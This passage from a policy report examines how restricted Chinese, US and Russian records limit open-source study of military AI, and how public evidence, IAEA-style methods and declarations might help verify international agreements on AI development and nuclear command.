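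China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), one of the affected databases, holds an estimated 90 per cent or more of the country's academic publications. On 1 April 2023 it cut off foreign access to theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The main journal collection remained available. Losing the theses and conference papers matters for tracking AI because engineers often describe unfinished work in them.

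CSET confirmed that its access to CNKI had changed in March 2023, but said this would not discourage it from doing its work. It later collected thousands of military procurement notices from 2023 and 2024, so the restrictions had not closed every source.

### Websites that no longer load abroad

Chinese government websites have also become hard to reach from other countries. In November 2025 Brussee tested all 13,508 sites on an official list, using home internet connections in 14 places. Of these sites, 91 per cent loaded from Shanghai, about 65 per cent from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from everywhere else.

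Most of these failures were probably not deliberate. About 10 per cent of the sites explicitly blocked foreign visitors, while about 40 per cent timed out, mainly because connections into China are slow and fragmented. Anhui province had consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court since September 2023, but many other authorities had not. Brussee suggests that local officials block foreigners because inspectors punish leaks and don't check whether a site works abroad, but he stresses that his evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

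A few important sites may have closed to foreigners since then. In *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, Li (2026) reported in June that many foreign users could no longer open the websites of the Communist Party's main training school and three ministries. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the party, but anyone abroad can test whether the sites load. Neither Brussee's tests nor Li's report shows whether foreigners can still read PLA procurement notices, since the sites Brussee tested and those Li names are civilian.

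Pages disappear for ordinary reasons too. MERICS tested 3,863 links to official documents from 2021 and found that 78 per cent still worked in July 2023. Most of the others failed because the whole site was unavailable or had been redesigned. Officials had removed the specific document in about 2 per cent of cases, so a dead link is weak evidence of a cover-up. Edited pages are more revealing. At least three local governments in Xinjiang took down reports containing population figures and put them back without the sensitive parts, so a researcher who had saved the originals could see what was missing.

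Closing records can also create false trends. Suppose the PLA's AI purchases rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, but the share that outsiders can see falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The visible count would drop from 800 to 720, a fall of 10 per cent, even though purchases had risen by 20 per cent. If the most sensitive notices disappeared first, the PLA would also seem to be shifting its purchases from weapons to office software.

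### Gaps in American and Russian records

The United States also withholds some data. USAspending publishes Pentagon contracts after a 90-day delay, so in early December 2026 researchers can see them only up to early September. The incomplete count can look like a sudden fall in contracts, as also happens with recent patent applications. The Pentagon's daily announcements of larger contracts fill part of the gap.

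The US government's AI.gov website had a page linking to each agency's list of AI uses until it disappeared after the change of administration in January 2025. The lists survive, but researchers now have to find each agency's page separately, which makes it easier to overlook an agency that has published nothing. The United States has also blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military sites, according to Brussee.

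Russia has closed much more of its defence procurement data. In late 2017 the government allowed the Defence Ministry and security services to make purchases through closed procedures, which helped protect suppliers from sanctions. It expanded this secrecy after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many Russian government websites also began blocking foreign visitors that year, partly to stop attackers from flooding them with traffic. A fall in visible Russian military AI contracts over these years would therefore be very weak evidence that the armed forces were buying less AI.

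### Checking work when the documents have gone

Critics could correct the Chinese warhead claim because Karber's slides listed his sources. Kulacki followed them to Hong Kong and searched old issues of *The Trend* until he found the article. Readers of CSET's 2026 study of Chinese requests can't do the same, because the notices are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld their citations. The researchers did invite readers with questions to contact them.

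Without the documents, outsiders can't check the translations in CSET's study or see whether the requests it quotes are typical. They could look for a similar pattern in new notices, but a different result might just mean that the PLA's needs or publishing habits had changed. The study may well be accurate, but readers have to rely more on CSET's reputation.

Researchers can make such work easier to check without publishing everything. They can save copies before a study comes out and let an outside reviewer read a random sample. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint can later show that the researchers didn't change a document, but not that the document was genuine. Brussee published the list of websites and offered the detailed test results on request.

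### Whether to publish

One argument for publishing is that if researchers kept quiet, intelligence agencies would read Chinese records anyway, but the public would have little besides official claims. Scharre (2023), in *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction*, calls transparency essential for managing the risks of competition between China and the United States. Publishing also lets others find mistakes. Kristensen and Lewis could challenge the figure of 3,000 warheads because other researchers had published estimates of China's plutonium.

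The case for holding back is that publicity may harm other people. Kerry Brown of King's College London told Times Higher Education that CNKI had helped many scholars with no political agenda. Another academic feared that researchers at obscure Chinese universities would become less visible abroad. A third warned that foreigners might have to ask contacts in China to take risks to send them data. A study may also be useful to policymakers for only a year or two, but a database that closes because of it could stay closed for much longer.

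Publishing a mistake can also do harm. Kristensen listed headlines about China having 3,000 warheads and worried that people would remember the number but forget the details. The Washington Post, which had covered Karber's work, did not agree to print a critical letter from Lewis.

How much researchers should withhold depends partly on whether publishing a detail would lead officials to close a source. A total or a general finding is less likely to do so than the address of an obscure website where a military unit posts its needs. It seems reasonable to publish the findings and method but keep that address private, as long as the site is still open and an independent reviewer can see the documents. The case for withholding citations is weaker for CSET's 2026 study because the notices had already gone offline, though doing so might still protect similar pages or the people who helped collect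 the notices.

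## Could open sources help to verify an agreement on AI?

Open sources could help verify an agreement that limits the building of very large AI systems, mainly by showing inspectors where to look. They would be much less useful for an agreement that keeps AI out of a particular part of a command system. In both cases the parties would need other evidence, because public records rarely show what software a computer is running.

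### Limits on building and limits on use

An agreement on developing AI might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require states to declare every data centre above a certain size. Breaking it would take thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, and a lot of cooling and electricity. These can leave traces in planning permits, customs records and satellite images.

An agreement on how AI is used might forbid AI that ranks targets for nuclear planners. A headquarters could break it with a few files and a server it already owns. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly any suitable hardware can run nearly any computation. Knowing the size of a data centre is therefore not enough to tell what it is doing, and an ordinary office server is even harder to judge from outside.

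Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of a state's million AI chips, leaving 10,000 missing. The largest models of 2025 took tens of thousands of leading chips to train, so the state would struggle to match those training runs with the missing chips. But Diablo Canyon's document search tool needed only eight chips, and 10,000 could run more than a thousand systems of that size. Counting chips can therefore limit how much training a state could hide, but it can't show whether a headquarters uses AI.

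Software can also change after a check. A state can show inspectors a weapon with an approved model, then install a different one, which Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem". Staff at a headquarters could similarly delete a forbidden program before an inspection and restore it from a copy afterwards. Emptying a data centre would take far longer, and people might notice.

A state that has kept AI out of its headquarters would also struggle to prove it. It can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one it might have to open up much of its command system, and so show a rival where to attack. This conflict between transparency and security is milder for data centres, where a visiting inspector would see little more than the building and its equipment.

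### How the nuclear agency came to use open sources

The best precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991 it concentrated on the material that countries declared. Iraq was "outwardly in full compliance", according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. After the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret weapons programme. The institute reports that they found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared as containing nuclear material.

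Open sources had not exposed the programme. According to an IAEA account of the inspections, the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but "no hard information was available". The press had been right to be suspicious, but its speculation was too vague to identify which buildings to visit. National governments held the little other information that existed, and gave the inspectors edited versions of it.

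After the discovery, the agency had to check whether declarations were complete, as well as whether they were correct, according to the *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information*. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more and give inspectors wider access. Open sources became more useful because secret sites are missing from declarations. The agency can also compare public information with what states declare and what its inspectors find, an advantage over outside researchers that Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) describe as unique.

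Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains how the agency does this:

1. Twice a day, its software collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts that match chosen keywords.
2. The software labels each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and AI predicts how relevant it is.
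3. The analyst responsible for that country keeps or discards the item and corrects the labels. This takes between five minutes and an hour a day.
4. The agency compares the items with the country's declarations and its own inspection results in a roughly annual review.

If open sources don't match what a state has declared, the agency can ask the state to explain. For example, a journal article might describe uranium experiments at a laboratory that the state never declared. The agency wouldn't treat the article as proof of cheating, because it could be wrong or the state might not have had to declare the work.

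In nuclear safeguards, open sources are still a supplement to other information. In a board document, the IAEA (2014) said that the "overwhelming majority" of information would continue to come from states and the agency's own work. The agency has since expanded its automatic collection of public material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), but analysts still validate what it collects.

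The IAEA stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran in February 2026, its director general told the board in June (IAEA (2026)). Another board document records that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA (2026)). Satellite images and news reports can't fully replace inspections, because they can show activity at a site but can't measure how much uranium is inside.

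The agency also uses intelligence from governments. *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, objected that the agency had never explained how it authenticates this intelligence. Public evidence has the advantage that anyone, including the accused state, can examine it, but someone still has to check it, as the claim about 3,000 Chinese warheads showed.

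### What the main studies propose

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concern building AI systems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. It classes five of these as national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's cooperation. The table gives the paper's examples of evasion and adds public information that might help with each method.

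| Method | What it could reveal | Public information that might help | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Large data centres and chip factories | Commercial satellite images | Build underground and release heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects | Leaks to the press | Tighten secrecy and employ fewer people |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained use of electricity | Grid statistics and connection requests | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
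| Customs data | A surge in chip imports | Commercial trade databases | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Company registers and tenders | Buy through shell companies |

The other five methods need more cooperation. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and chips could report their location or any forbidden use. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that no single method is foolproof, but argue that one method can cover another's weaknesses. This works best when a project that evades one method doesn't also evade the others. A small project in an existing military building could escape all five methods in the table unless somebody revealed it.

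*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, whereas a state could spread a training run over many small sites. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but most of the study's other methods would take years to develop. Trade and procurement records could help to find missing chips, though Costello's study of Chinese purchases found that buyers often disguised chips inside other equipment.

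Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that states would spread training over many sites and use AI for their most secret work. They still concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, although weapons are an exception. They also found that research and policy changes now could make later agreements easier to verify.

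| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

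Verification of data centres is expected to improve through new equipment and cooperation, not through open sources. Chips or network devices would produce "cryptographic commitments", short codes that can later confirm what a piece of data was without revealing it. The state would later supply the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had checked. There, the codes would prove that nobody had altered the data, and software would test whether the computing had broken the rules without showing the data to the other side. Outside observation would mainly help to find data centres that the state had not declared.

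Weapons are harder to verify because revealing almost any detail of their design could help an enemy. A state could prove that a drone's own computer can't fire its weapon, but an automated system elsewhere might send the command instead. A nuclear headquarters would raise both problems, even though its computers stay in one place.

In a study, Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec rates a public database of AI-related news and records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies. Voluntary reporting by AI developers is rated medium, and compulsory lists of data centre hardware are rated low because they would require an international body with the power to demand them.

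The high rating means the database would be easy to set up, not that it would catch many violations. An online post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a similar system to find secret training runs by combining tenders, building permits, energy use, job adverts and trade records. The author calls the idea "very raw" and took the suggested sources from a chatbot. No one has tested either proposal against a state that was trying to hide something. Checking limits on AI use would also require records closer to the users, such as military training courses and instructions for opening accounts.

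### Four uses for public evidence

Public evidence could prompt an inspection. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, shows how this might work. Under its *Article X*, a new international agency would pool information from governments and whistleblowers. If the agency received credible information about dangerous AI activities, a majority of its executive council could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles until then.

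That is probably fast enough to stop a state emptying a large data centre, but it leaves plenty of time to delete a program. The draft also allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country, so good leads would be valuable. Suppose five of 100 suspicious sites hold secret chips. If inspectors visit 20 sites at random, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If public records let them rule out 60 innocent sites first, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

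Public evidence could also help to check declarations. If a state listed its data centres, researchers could compare the list with building permits, tenders and satellite images, and the state could be asked to explain any large site missing from it. For a limit on use, each side could declare which AI systems its nuclear headquarters had, which would give researchers something to check award notices against. If a notice showed the purchase of an undeclared system, the state would need to explain it.

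A third use is to support whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful when the stakes are high, because a government can choose only loyal staff and keep witnesses away from inspectors. For nuclear command, their doubts seem better founded. But if an insider did come forward, public records could make their account more credible. Someone who described a secret targeting tool might be able to point to an old job advert for an instructor at the same base.

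Article X would give whistleblowers anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for them and their families. Wasil and colleagues also suggest paying for verified information. They cite three whistleblowers whose reports of misused customer money at the bank Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. Large rewards could attract false reports, which is another reason to check each report against independent records.

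A state that learns of a violation from a spy may keep quiet to protect the source. If public evidence, such as a satellite image or a contract, supports the same conclusion, the state can make the accusation without mentioning the spy.

The fourth use is to make cheating harder. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would have to avoid public tenders, disguise its electricity use and buy chips through intermediaries. Each step would cost money and let more people into the secret. Hiding a small command program would take little extra money or effort, because the military already keeps such work secret.

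Article X would forbid "deliberate concealment measures" that hinder national technical means. The wording closely follows the 1972 US–Soviet treaty on missile defences, where it protected observation by satellites and other technical systems. It isn't clear whether the ban would cover public records. A state that blocked foreigners from its procurement website might argue that the ban applies only to hiding things from such systems. Negotiators who wanted to rely on open sources would have to mention them explicitly.

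### Checking a pledge of human control

Compliance with the Biden–Xi statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would be hard to verify from open sources. The statement includes no verification arrangements, and it does not clearly rule out AI that detects missiles or ranks the president's options.

| Possible evidence | What it suggests | How strong it would be |
|---|---|---|
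| An official repeats the pledge | Compliance | Very weak, since a government that had broken it would probably do the same |
| Published procedures require people to authorise a launch | Compliance | Fairly weak, because there could be secret exceptions |
| A contract covers AI that summarises warnings | Neither | Almost none, since the pledge allows this |
| A request asks for software that can order a launch by itself | Interest in a violation | Moderate, although the buyer may never receive it |
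| An order removes the people who approve a launch | Violation | Strong, if the order is genuine |
| An insider produces documents about an automatic launch mode in service | Violation | Strong, if someone else can confirm them |

Evidence of a violation could be much stronger than evidence of compliance, but it is much less likely to become public. Governments would classify the last three kinds of document in the table, so a search that found nothing would barely raise confidence that a state was complying.

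Russia wasn't part of the Biden–Xi statement, but its Perimeter system shows why outsiders might not notice software replacing people. If Russia replaced Perimeter's launch crew with software, the bunker and rockets could look the same in a satellite image.

The broader 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States would be slightly easier to test. It extends to "informing" a nuclear decision, so a contract for AI that summarises warnings would be relevant. But the contract wouldn't show whether officers examine the original data or just accept the summary.

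Governments could make such pledges easier to check by making them more specific. For example, they could agree that no launch order may leave a headquarters until two people have each entered a code. A published order that dropped this rule would be clear evidence of a violation. Inspectors could also watch a drill, though they would learn only about that equipment on that day, and a hidden program might enter the codes. States might refuse even this limited access, since seeing how launch orders travel could help an enemy block them.

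### Would open countries be at a disadvantage?

An agreement that depended on open sources for verification would be unfair to countries that publish more. Suppose two countries each break it five times. In the more open country, each violation has a 40 per cent chance of leaving a public trace, so researchers would find two on average. In the more secretive country the chance is 5 per cent, so researchers would most likely find none, and the open country would look like the only violator.

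Such an agreement could also leave both countries with less public information than before, because it would give each a reason to publish less. China restricted access to several databases after foreign researchers used them to study its military, and it would have more reason to do so under an agreement, because a single tender could lead to an inspection. The United States might decide that its contract notices were helping a rival that published nothing similar.

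The best remedy is probably to start from agreed declarations, in which each side answers the same questions in the same detail, whatever it normally publishes. Inspectors and researchers would use public records to test the answers. A country would gain less by closing its websites because it would still have to make its declaration. The declarations could stay confidential, as those to the IAEA do. Outside researchers could not then check them directly, but they could send the inspectors anything suspicious.

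The parties could also promise to keep certain records open, such as notices for buildings above an agreed size, and to give warning before withdrawing them. Equal limits on inspections would help stop the more open country from receiving most of them. Inspectors would have to treat finding nothing in a secretive country's records as weaker evidence of compliance than finding nothing in an open country's. These rules would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, because journalists and whistleblowers would still face much greater risks in some countries than in others.

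States would find it easiest to agree on declarations for large data centres, where outsiders can already see many of the buildings. A full list of the software in a nuclear headquarters would be far more dangerous to share. States might accept a shorter declaration of which steps in a launch require a human, but public records could rarely show whether it was true.
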